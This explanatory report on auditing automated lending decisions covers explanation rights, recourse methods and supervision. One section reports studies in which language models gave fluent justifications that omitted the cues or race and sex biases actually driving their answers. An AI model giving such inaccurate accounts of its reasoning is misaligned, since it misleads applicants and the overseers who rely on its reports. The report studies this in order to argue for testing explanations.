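Lenders can make the same mistake in their notices. Software often stops at the first rule an applicant fails, so the record might contain only the missed payment. The lender would then give him only that reason. He might wait a year before applying again, and then be refused because of a recent change of job. A joint replay would have revealed the employment rule at the start.

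Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 facts make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations in all. The auditor can instead work backwards from an approval, starting with the version of the man's file in the last row and restoring one problem at a time. Restoring the missed payment produces a refusal, and so does restoring the two months in the job. With 20 facts, this takes 20 runs and finds every fact that is enough to cause a refusal by itself.

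The reverse test shows that the woman in district A was refused because of three weaknesses combined, unlike the man, who had two separate grounds for refusal. The average approved applicant scores 54 points, and putting any one of her four facts into that applicant's file does not come close to causing a refusal. With both her credit score and her debts, the total is 15.5 points, still above the cut-off. Adding her address lowers it to 7.5, which is below the cut-off.

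Many analysts of machine-learning models use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility among factors. The method replaces the factors one after another in every possible order and averages the effect of each. On the example scorecard, where the points add up, it gives the same shortfalls as the table above. In the man's case, it gives each ground half the responsibility, whereas changing one ground at a time misses both. However, some of the files it creates may be implausible.

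### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any refusal, and a lender may be tempted to copy it into the notice. Whether the justification is accurate can be tested, because a stated reason implies predictions about other cases. Suppose a model writes that it refused the woman because her debt payments take 41% of her income and she has been in her job for only 14 months. If this is the full explanation:

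- lower debts or a longer time in the job should make approval more likely
- an address outside district A should make no difference
- the model should also refuse otherwise similar applicants with higher debts and less time in the job

The auditor can check the third prediction without rerunning the model, by searching the archive for approved applicants who were worse on both counts, much as bank examiners look for overlap approvals. The other two need several runs of each version, since a single changed decision could be due to chance. In each run, the model should write a new justification. Supplying the old one would give it a ready-made argument for refusal, so the test would no longer show how it responds to the changed facts.

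Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They had models, including GPT-4, explain an answer, then checked whether someone could use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. The predictions were often wrong, and more convincing explanations weren't more reliable. This is a problem for any lender that relies on staff to judge whether the justifications sound right.

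A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to multiple-choice questions, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The cues led the models to choose wrong answers more often, but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read for those answers mentioned the cue. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that reason at length before they answer. When a hint had affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

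Karvonen and Marks examined models' written reasoning in hiring tests, a setting closer to lending. When models favoured Black and female candidates, their reasoning contained no sign that race or sex had played any part, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias.

None of these models is current, and newer ones may give more accurate reasons. The tests also didn't involve any real lender's notices. But the results are a good reason to treat a model's justification as a claim to test. A justification can also be useless without being false. In the *Reckon* demonstration, for example, runs with different outcomes stored the same rationale.

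A lender can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract income and debts from documents, and making the decision with a scorecard. The lender can then take its reasons for a refusal from the scorecard's points. An auditor would still have to check that the model extracted the figures correctly.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's highest court has suggested a kind of explanation that closely resembles the result of a replay. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which would not fully explain it, citing trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder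 to understand.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which a variation in CK's data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

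The Court of Justice of the European Union used slightly different words in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), writing that such an explanation "could in particular be appropriate". The press release isn't binding, and both versions describe an option that companies aren't obliged to use.

The judgment is less clear about how anyone would check such an explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have let CK check whether the company's account was true. The Court of Justice didn't make these disclosures a minimum requirement, but it ruled that the company would have to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had sent her.

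If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person can see. An authority that held the model and CK's record could ask an expert to replay the decision. The judgment does not require this, but it would protect the company's secrets better than publishing the formula.

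The Consumer Credit Directive (EU 2023/2225) gives borrowers a more specific right. It has applied since 20 November 2026, through the laws of each member state, and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess someone's creditworthiness, that person can ask for human intervention. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

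The directive's right is broader than the GDPR right CK used because it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, not only when the decision is based solely on it. A lender therefore can't avoid it by having an employee approve each score. When the lender refuses an application, it must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and explain how to contest the decision.

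A reviewer who only looks at the same score again will add little. Suppose the woman in district A objects that the lender overlooked some of her income, and that her true debt-to-income ratio is 38%. Rerunning her file with the corrected figure gives 10.5 points, so the mistake caused the refusal. If the true ratio were 40%, she would have only 6.5 points and would still be refused, and the reviewer could then consider her other objections.

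Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role a high-risk AI system, such as credit-assessment software, played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. But the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it may add little for borrowers whom the GDPR or the directive covers. It is also unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

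### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. Its legislature passed a law on AI decisions in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

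Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender that refuses an applicant to describe in plain language, within 30 days, the decision and the role of any automated system that materially influenced it. The applicant can ask for the system's name and version, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output.

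A single notice can meet both federal and Colorado requirements if it contains everything each requires. An ordinary federal notice may not meet Colorado's, because Regulation B doesn't require lenders to describe the role software played. Colorado also requires lenders to keep compliance records for at least three years. These may include the system's version identifiers, which an auditor would need for a replay.

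The law also covers some offers of credit on worse terms than "similarly situated consumers" receive, if the terms are bad enough to limit access to the loan. The law doesn't define "similarly situated", so lenders and the state may have to argue about which differences count. A written specification of relevant similarity would help settle that, and a replay could then show whether an irrelevant fact had raised the applicant's interest rate.

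Colorado has now adopted detailed rules under the law. They set out when a company may decline a request for human review, and they cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The August draft went further than the statute by requiring companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and rejecting generic references to "internal policies", according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Both requirements closely resemble those in Regulation B.

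Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, so a refused applicant can't sue under them. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the state's assurance that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this assurance isn't binding and asks for at least a year's delay. The assurance also suggests that companies are unlikely to be penalized at first for giving applicants careless or unhelpful explanations.

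### Explaining without replaying

None of these laws requires a replay audit, even if it requires an explanation of the decision. A US lender can choose its reasons by comparing an applicant's points with averages it worked out when it built the scorecard, without ever rerunning the application with a different address. A European lender can describe its procedure and principles without calculating what would have happened to someone with different data, unless a court or regulator asks for that calculation. Colorado's human reviewers have to look at the evidence, but they don't have to run the software again.

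Explanations also go to one person at a time, usually after a refusal, while consistency depends on how a lender treats many people. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the district penalty caused 70 refusals, 60 of which went to Black applicants. The lender could promptly send all 70 people an accurate notice naming their district without ever counting how many people the penalty had affected.

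## Checking the advice on how to be approved

An applicant can receive an accurate notice naming her district and still not know what to do next. Recourse is a change an applicant could make that would turn a refusal into an approval, and it can differ from the reasons for the refusal. The woman in district A had a higher credit score than applicants who only just qualified, so her lender could leave the score out of the principal reasons. But raising it from 655 to 666 would give her the 5.5 points she lacks. A refusal can also be due entirely to a recent bankruptcy, which the applicant can't change.

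### The nearest approved file

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the file that is closest to the refused one and gets the desired result:

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual file, x′ is a candidate replacement, f(x′) is the model's score for the replacement, and y′ is the score she needs. The distance between the two files is d(x, x′). The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the target, and the software keeps raising it until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance formula is:

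d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The sum runs over every fact k in the file. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an applicant's value for that fact and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when applicants vary a lot on that fact. The formula also favours changing a few facts over changing all of them slightly, which makes the result easier to explain.

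The advice depends on who else applied. Suppose the deviation is 40 points for credit scores and 6 percentage points for debt-to-income. The woman could gain the 5.5 points she needs by raising her credit score by 11, a distance of 11 ÷ 40 = 0.28, or by cutting her debt ratio by 2.75 points, a distance of 2.75 ÷ 6 = 0.46. The search would recommend raising her credit score. If the other applicants' credit scores were more alike, with a deviation of 20, the distance for the credit score change would double to 0.55 and the search would recommend cutting debt.

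Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted law students' grades, and some of the results were useless as advice. With a cruder distance formula, one version of the search gave a student a race value of −1.0 in a field that could only be 0 or 1. Another version raised the same student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. When they restricted race to those two values, the search changed every Black student's race to white. That result is useful to an auditor because it shows that the model used race, but no student could act on it.

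### Only changes the applicant can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes the person can actually make:

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists how much each fact changes, so x + a is the file afterwards, and f(x + a) = +1 means the model approves it. A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. It might include lowering her debts but not her age, and changing a doctorate from "no" to "yes" but not the reverse. The cost function measures how hard each action is for someone starting from x.

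For models that add up weighted facts, as the example scorecard does, software can either find the easiest action that would lead to approval or prove that none exists. This took less than a tenth of a second per person in Ustun and colleagues' tests. The proof matters because a search that finds no route to approval may have missed one. Ustun and colleagues suggest printing the possible changes in the adverse action notice.

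The result is only as realistic as A(x). If A(x) sets loose enough limits on income, a person counts as having recourse even if they would have to raise their salary from $50,000 to $1 million. Ustun and colleagues accept loose limits to avoid wrongly declaring that someone has no recourse, and rely on the cost function to expose absurd cases.

### The raise that comes with a new job

The woman in district A needs a debt-to-income ratio of 38.25%. She can get there by cutting her monthly debt payments by $110, from $1,640 to $1,530, or by keeping her debts the same and raising her monthly income from $4,000 to about $4,288. Both are within her power, so a lender might suggest either. But people often get a raise by changing jobs, which would reset her months in the current job to zero.

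| What she does | Debt-to-income | Months in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 14 | 4.5 | Refused |
| Cuts debt payments by $110 | 38.25% | 14 | 10 | Approved |
| Gets a raise to $4,288 from her present employer | 38.25% | 14 | 10 | Approved |
| Takes a new job at $4,288 | 38.25% | 0 | 3 | Refused |
| Takes a new job at $4,720 | 34.75% | 0 | 10 | Approved |

If she followed the advice by changing jobs, her score would end up lower than when she started. The approved file in the third row is plausible, and other applicants may have files like it, but she can't reach it by changing jobs.

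Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that, for this reason, lenders should recommend interventions, meaning actions together with their consequences, instead of nearest counterfactuals. A counterfactual shows applicants what their file needs to look like, but not how to get it there. Their method replaces x + a with the file that would result from the action, calculated with a causal model. The test for counterfactual fairness uses a causal model in much the same way, but changes a protected attribute instead of the facts the applicant acts on.

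The consequences of a change can also help the applicant. One of their examples uses the same approval rule as Alvarez and Ruggieri's invented bank, which requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. In the nearest counterfactual, he adds $5,000 to his balance. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to his balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. By the researchers' measure, which divides each change by the fact's range in the data, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding the $5,000 directly.

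Karimi and colleagues also tested 50 refused people in public German credit records. Acting on the nearest counterfactual took an average of 39% more effort than the best intervention under one type of model, and 65% more under another. One man's nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the best intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. They prove that the best intervention can't take more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual when the causal model is right, so the direction of these results was certain in advance. The size of the difference depends on causal equations that they fitted to the same data.

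### How much a lender has to know about cause and effect

The method requires a list of which facts influence which others, the strength of each influence, and an assumption that no hidden factor affects several of them at once. Some of these influences are obvious without a statistical model. For example, a new job resets the tenure field. Karimi and colleagues mention that a single action can change both income and length of employment, but leave this case for later work. A lender could handle it by advising on actions such as "change jobs" and listing every field that each action changes.

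It is harder to predict how people will behave. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. In dollars, suppose the required margin is $1,000 a month and an applicant has $500. If spending stays fixed, a $500 raise is enough. If he spends a share α of every extra dollar, he needs:

Raise = $500 ÷ (1 − α)

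He needs a raise of $1,000 to get the loan if he spends half of any raise, and $2,500 if he spends 80%. If he spends all of it, no raise will get him the loan.

Plečko and colleagues' more basic point is that people reapply in changed circumstances, so advice has only a probability of working. They compare reapplying to resitting an exam, where a student's ability stays much the same but stress and sleep vary. In their example, a student who fails and then attends the teaching assistants' office hours has a 76% chance of passing, given the true ability, stress and sleep behind the first attempt. Someone who sees only the first mark would put the chance at 50%. They also construct two causal models that no amount of ordinary or experimental data could distinguish, even though the same action would succeed for a particular person under one model and fail under the other.

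Records of the same people before and after they acted would help check the advice, and lenders collect some of these when a refused applicant reapplies. Plečko and colleagues show how to learn from such pairs, but their paired records were simulated from home-equity credit data. Real records would cover only people who chose to reapply.

Applicants also know things about their own lives that the lender doesn't. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds personal limits to the causal approach and proposes a simple way to ask people for them. For example, someone who cares for a parent may be unable to work longer hours, even though the lender's general rules treat income as changeable.

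### Replaying the advice

An auditor can test a lender's advice much like a stated reason:

1. Turn each recommendation into an action, with all its consequences for the file.
2. Run the altered file on the model that made the decision, several times if its answers vary.
3. Store the altered file with the date of the advice.
4. Run it again on any new model before the lender starts using it.

The second step catches the job-change mistake and also shows that the advice only just works. Cutting payments by $110 brings the woman to exactly 10 points, so the lender would refuse her again if her credit score fell by one point in the meantime.

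The fourth step is necessary because Ustun and colleagues define recourse against a fixed model, and lenders replace their models. Suppose the woman takes six months to reduce her payments by $110. On the original scorecard she would now have 13 points, because she has also gained six months in her job. But if the lender has meanwhile switched to a version that gives a quarter of a point for each month in the job instead of half, she scores 8 and is refused, after doing everything the lender asked. If it had told her to cut $150, she would have scored exactly 10 on the new version.

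Before switching, the lender could have calculated how much of its recent advice would survive:

Survival rate = advised files that both models approve ÷ advised files that the old model approves

If the rate is low, the lender can warn the people affected, or honour the old advice for a stated period and make some loans that the new model would refuse. Building a margin into the advice also helps, but everyone then has to meet a stricter target, including those who reapply before the model changes. An auditor should report the rate even if the lender had good reasons for changing the model.

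### Reasons that applicants cannot act on

Many lenders choose the reasons in their notices with software that ranks facts by their contribution to the score. Two common tools are SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the area around one applicant's file. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the highest-ranked facts offered a way to get approved. Their responsiveness score for fact j is:

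μⱼ(x) = share of the possible changes to fact j that lead to approval

In one example, an applicant has three loans and could reduce them to two, one or none. The model approves two of those three options, so the score for the number of loans is 2/3. Age scores zero because nobody can choose to change it.

For the woman in district A, time in the job also scores zero, because no length of employment would get her approved. The score for her debt ratio depends on which changes count as possible. If she could move to any whole percentage from 0 to 100, 39 of the 100 alternatives to her current 41% would get her approved, a score of 0.39. If only reductions count, 39 of 41 would, a score of 0.95. Neither score is her chance of success, because people don't pick their debts at random.

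Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and gave each refused person up to four reasons. The table covers logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Dataset and model | No recourse | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No SHAP reason responsive | No LIME reason responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
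| Home equity, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% | 93.2% |
| German credit, logistic | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% | 65.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% | 41.8% |

Of the people the first model refused, more than a fifth had no recourse at all, and 77.3% received a list of SHAP reasons on which no single change would have got them approved. Removing unchangeable facts before choosing the SHAP reasons lowered that share only to 70.3%.

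The number of refused people left without recourse varied widely by model. On the home-equity data, it was more than twice as high with XGBoost as with logistic regression. On the largest dataset, a random forest left 0.2% without recourse, compared with 15.6% for logistic regression. A lender choosing between models of similar accuracy has good reason to check this figure first.

These are not rates for real lenders. To check every possibility, the researchers sorted each fact into categories, which can hide or create routes to approval. They also ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone, so real applicants would probably have fewer options than the table suggests.

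Some of the routes to approval were bizarre. In a version with exact figures, one person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approved only by earning at least $581 less. A test from the directional list would flag both cases. A notice that lists only "income" would lead the second applicant to try to earn more.

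Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who have no recourse and alerting the developers or regulators instead. Alerting them is sensible, but a US lender can't withhold its reasons, because Regulation B entitles applicants to the reasons even if they can't act on them. Someone with no recourse may also want to correct an error or challenge the decision. A better notice would give the reasons and say that no change the applicant can make now would alter the result. Sometimes the right advice is to wait. The man refused for a missed payment and a two-month-old job can't fix either problem this week, but both will eventually stop counting against him.

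### Do similar applicants face similar effort?

Two groups can have equal approval rates while the refused members of one group have much further to go. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define an applicant's effort as the lowest cost of any feasible set of changes that would get them approved. They then compare the averages:

Effort gap = |average effort of refused women − average effort of refused men|

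Their data cover 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. The women and men had almost identical credit scores and default rates, but the women had lower incomes and smaller loans. Even when the researchers trained a model to equalise approval rates, the women it refused were further from approval than the men it refused.

Adding a penalty for the effort gap during training reduced the gap by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. A version that included the knock-on effects of each action reduced the gap by more than 90%, but its predictions were less accurate and expected loan losses rose.

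One reason for caution is that the records include only loans that lenders had granted, so "refused" means that the researchers' model would have refused them. Another is that the difference between the women's and men's distributions of effort varied a lot across five runs. On a scale where 0 means identical, it averaged 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.093. Also, the smallest causal penalty removed over 90% of the gap between the averages but lowered the difference between the distributions only from 0.126 to 0.108.

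The formula they use for logistic regression also limits what the effort gap can add:

Effort = shortfall in score ÷ largest rise in score that one unit of effort can buy

The denominator is the same for everyone, so comparing the two groups' effort is the same as comparing how far they fell short. The comparison can't account for a raise being harder for some people to get than for others.

The effort scores themselves are questionable. For one refused applicant earning $92,000 a year, Fang and colleagues list five plans, all requiring a co-borrower. One requires about $7,000 more income and another about $99,000 more, yet their effort scores are 0.1587 and 0.1602. The second plan requires a smaller improvement in credit score, but few people would call the two equally hard.

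A lender can also narrow the gap without helping anyone. Suppose two refused women are 4 and 8 points short, an average of 6, and two refused men are 2 and 6 points short, an average of 4. If the lender tightens its rule so that it also refuses a woman who now falls half a point short, the women's average drops to about 4.2 and the gap almost disappears. Fang and colleagues think something like this may have happened in their own experiment, with the penalty leading the model to refuse some borderline applicants it would otherwise have approved. An auditor should therefore report approval rates alongside effort, and compare models on the same set of refused people.

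Fang and colleagues don't treat a gap as proof of unfairness, since one group may be further from approval for reasons that bear on repayment. A replay audit can make a narrower comparison by matching refused applicants on the facts that may properly affect the decision, then comparing the least demanding advice that works for each. If the woman in district A must cut her debt payments by $110 while an otherwise identical applicant outside the district already qualifies, the whole difference in effort comes from the address.

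### Better scores and better borrowers

A lender might object that following the advice can raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. For example, an applicant who opens credit card accounts just to improve her score does not become a safer borrower. If the lender approves her and she defaults, both of them are harmed.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models what happens after people follow a lender's advice. Each action has separate effects on the facts in the file and on the person's true ability to repay. When people follow advice that changes only the file, the score predicts repayment less accurately. The lender then retrains its model, and the old advice stops working. The researchers look for a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged after everyone has followed its advice.

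In simulations by Avasarala and colleagues, models that allowed for people's responses did better than an ordinary model, and the advantage grew as the responses became stronger. Repeated retraining settled within a few rounds on data from Taiwanese credit card customers, but never did on partly invented loan data when the responses were strong. The mathematical guarantee of stability applied only when responses were practically zero. For the Taiwanese data, the simulations used another model's scores instead of actual repayment outcomes, so the results don't show that real borrowers who followed such advice would repay more often.

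The objection applies much more to some advice than to other advice. Cutting debt payments by $110 leaves the woman with more money to repay a new loan, so it probably lowers her risk as well as raising her score. Moving across the boundary of district A would raise her score by 8 points without changing her job, income or debts. If she is equally likely to repay at either address, the penalty is at fault rather than the advice that exposed it. Applicants may also game a rule once they know it, so lenders have a reason to prefer advice that also lowers risk.

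A replay can't show which kind a recommendation is, because it shows how the model scores the new file, not whether the borrower repays. To find out, the lender has to follow up the people it approved after they took its advice and compare their default rate with that of borrowers who had the same score when they first applied. If the people who took the advice default more often, the advice may be improving scores more than finances. But the two groups may have differed from the start, so the comparison would be stronger if the lender randomly chose which of several workable recommendations each applicant received.

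## Who controls the audit and how it can be gamed

A replay requires the lender's records and a working copy of its system, so whoever holds them, usually the lender or its software vendor, largely decides who can audit.

### Who can run a replay

| Who runs it | What they can usually see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | Everything it stored | It chooses what to test and what to publish |
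| A software vendor | Its own model | It may not know the lender's cut-offs, overrides or final decisions |
| A bank supervisor | Whatever it asks the bank for | It keeps its findings confidential |
| A court's expert | Whatever the judge orders the lender to disclose | The work starts only after a dispute |
| An outside researcher | Public data, and sometimes a model's answers | There is no archive to replay |

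A lender auditing its own decisions has the best access but is the least independent auditor. It may also be able to keep the results private. Section 1002.15 of Regulation B lets a lender withhold the results of some self-tests from regulators and people who sue, provided the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. This covers only tests that produce information the lender couldn't have derived from its existing files. A replay produces new decisions on altered copies of those files, so it isn't clear whether it qualifies.

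An outside reviewer's finding of no bias is hard to assess without knowing what the reviewer tested. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Bank Director's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* reports that the state objected to Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's school, which it said had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic students. Earnest denied the allegations and said that a reputable third party had reviewed its underwriting and found no evidence for them. A replay that changed only the applicant's race could have found nothing even if changing the school would have had a large effect.

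Outside researchers find lenders harder to test than employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send invented résumés to real firms, but lying on a loan application to a US bank can be a federal crime. People who test lenders with matched pairs of customers therefore usually have them enquire about loans but not apply.

A law can require independent audits and still let firms decide whether they need one. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide whether their software is covered.

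### What US lenders already test

The best account of lenders' own testing comes from Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators from dozens of organisations. Lenders typically sort their models by how directly the models affect consumers, then test the riskiest ones most.

Staff try to prevent disparate treatment by reviewing whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and measuring how closely it correlates with a protected attribute. One former regulator described green, yellow and red lists of inputs, with the red ones banned. On the example scorecard, the debt-to-income percentage would probably be green and the address yellow or red.

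Testing for disparate impact was much less uniform. Many lenders compared outcomes between groups. One compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and treated the model as low-risk if it didn't widen the existing gaps. A lawyer at another lender said the bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because the bank wasn't sure what it would change.

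Many lenders that find a disparity look for an alternative model that reduces it. Most of the lenders interviewed described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best, while others accept no loss of performance. Unlike a replay, which keeps the model fixed, retraining without the address lets other inputs partly substitute for it.

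Even inside a bank, the people who could fix a problem may not see it. Many lenders keep data on race, and the results of fairness tests, away from the staff who build the models, so that race cannot influence the design. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, since repeated runs could reveal applicants' race indirectly. A compliance team could share a replay's result with modellers more easily, because it could report that the address lowers applicants' scores by 8 points without revealing anyone's race. But executives would still decide whether to remove the penalty. Several participants said the business side can overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

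The prospect of a regulator's examination drove most of this work, more than the fear of lawsuits did. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," one lawyer said. Examiners also influenced what lenders left out of their tests. According to one engineer, tests mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

The sample isn't representative, and it includes nobody from small lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their employers too favorably, though many were blunt. The larger problem is that the interviews describe a system of federal supervision that has since changed a great deal.

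### What federal examiners look for now

In 2025, the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact and told its examiners not to request or review banks' own disparate impact analyses (OCC, *Fair Lending*, 2025).

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty model. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says this is because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional credit models, but banks will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The previous figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance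 for Banks* (2026).

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The new definition of a model excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The example scorecard would therefore count as a model if the lender had estimated the points from repayment data, but perhaps not if a manager had simply chosen them.

Two opinion pieces in American Banker disagree about leaving the newest systems out of the guidance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules didn't fit language models but argues that removing them without a replacement is dangerous. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the guidance's flexibility as an honest response to a changing technology.

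The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence. It covers credit decisions and, according to OCC (2026), applies more to generative and agentic systems than to other models. The OCC suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure rather than its technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

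The framework imposes no requirements on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises its 16 components, which mostly list things a bank "may" do. These include documenting a system's purpose and considering how long to retain data such as prompts, outputs and logs. A bank that followed every suggestion would probably hold much of what a replay needs, but an examiner couldn't cite the framework to demand it.

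### Better Markets' criticism and the OCC's position

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three main objections:

- The framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and it leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending.
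- It omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks.
- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

A week earlier, the group had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI.

The OCC says that the framework is a resource for examiners and that the law already covers banks' conduct. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency expects banks to operate safely, soundly and lawfully whatever technology they use, and plans to update the framework regularly.

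The first objection is strong on enforcement but somewhat overstated. Under the framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank's legal duties stay the same even though AI can make an outcome harder to explain. Regulation B therefore still entitles the refused applicant to accurate reasons. But the framework only gives examiners considerations they may use, so a bank could go through an examination without anyone checking those reasons.

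The objection about boards is weaker because the framework does discuss their role, though only as something boards "may" take on. The charge of inconsistency has some basis, since the framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk and says banks need not define a separate appetite for it, but also suggests that boards may set one.

Examiners are still looking at AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about it in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go further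 than the federal agencies have on agentic AI. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the agencies to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works because supervision is confidential. Confidentiality may encourage banks to be candid, but it also hides poor practice. When the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the OCC's fair lending work, it read the files of 15 examinations, too few to generalise from.

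### Four ways an audit can go wrong

A lender that controls the audit can get a reassuring result from an unfair system, sometimes without meaning to.

The archive may contain only selected cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the lender refused 370 people, 70 of them because of the district penalty. An auditor with the full archive would find that moving applicants out of the district reverses 19% of refusals. That figure would fall to about 10% if half of the 70 files were missing, and to zero if all of them were.

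Someone may also choose the definition of similarity after seeing the results. If the auditor finds that surnames affect scores, the lender can say that surnames help it detect fraud and should have been on the policy list. That could be true, but an explanation offered only after a bad result deserves less trust.

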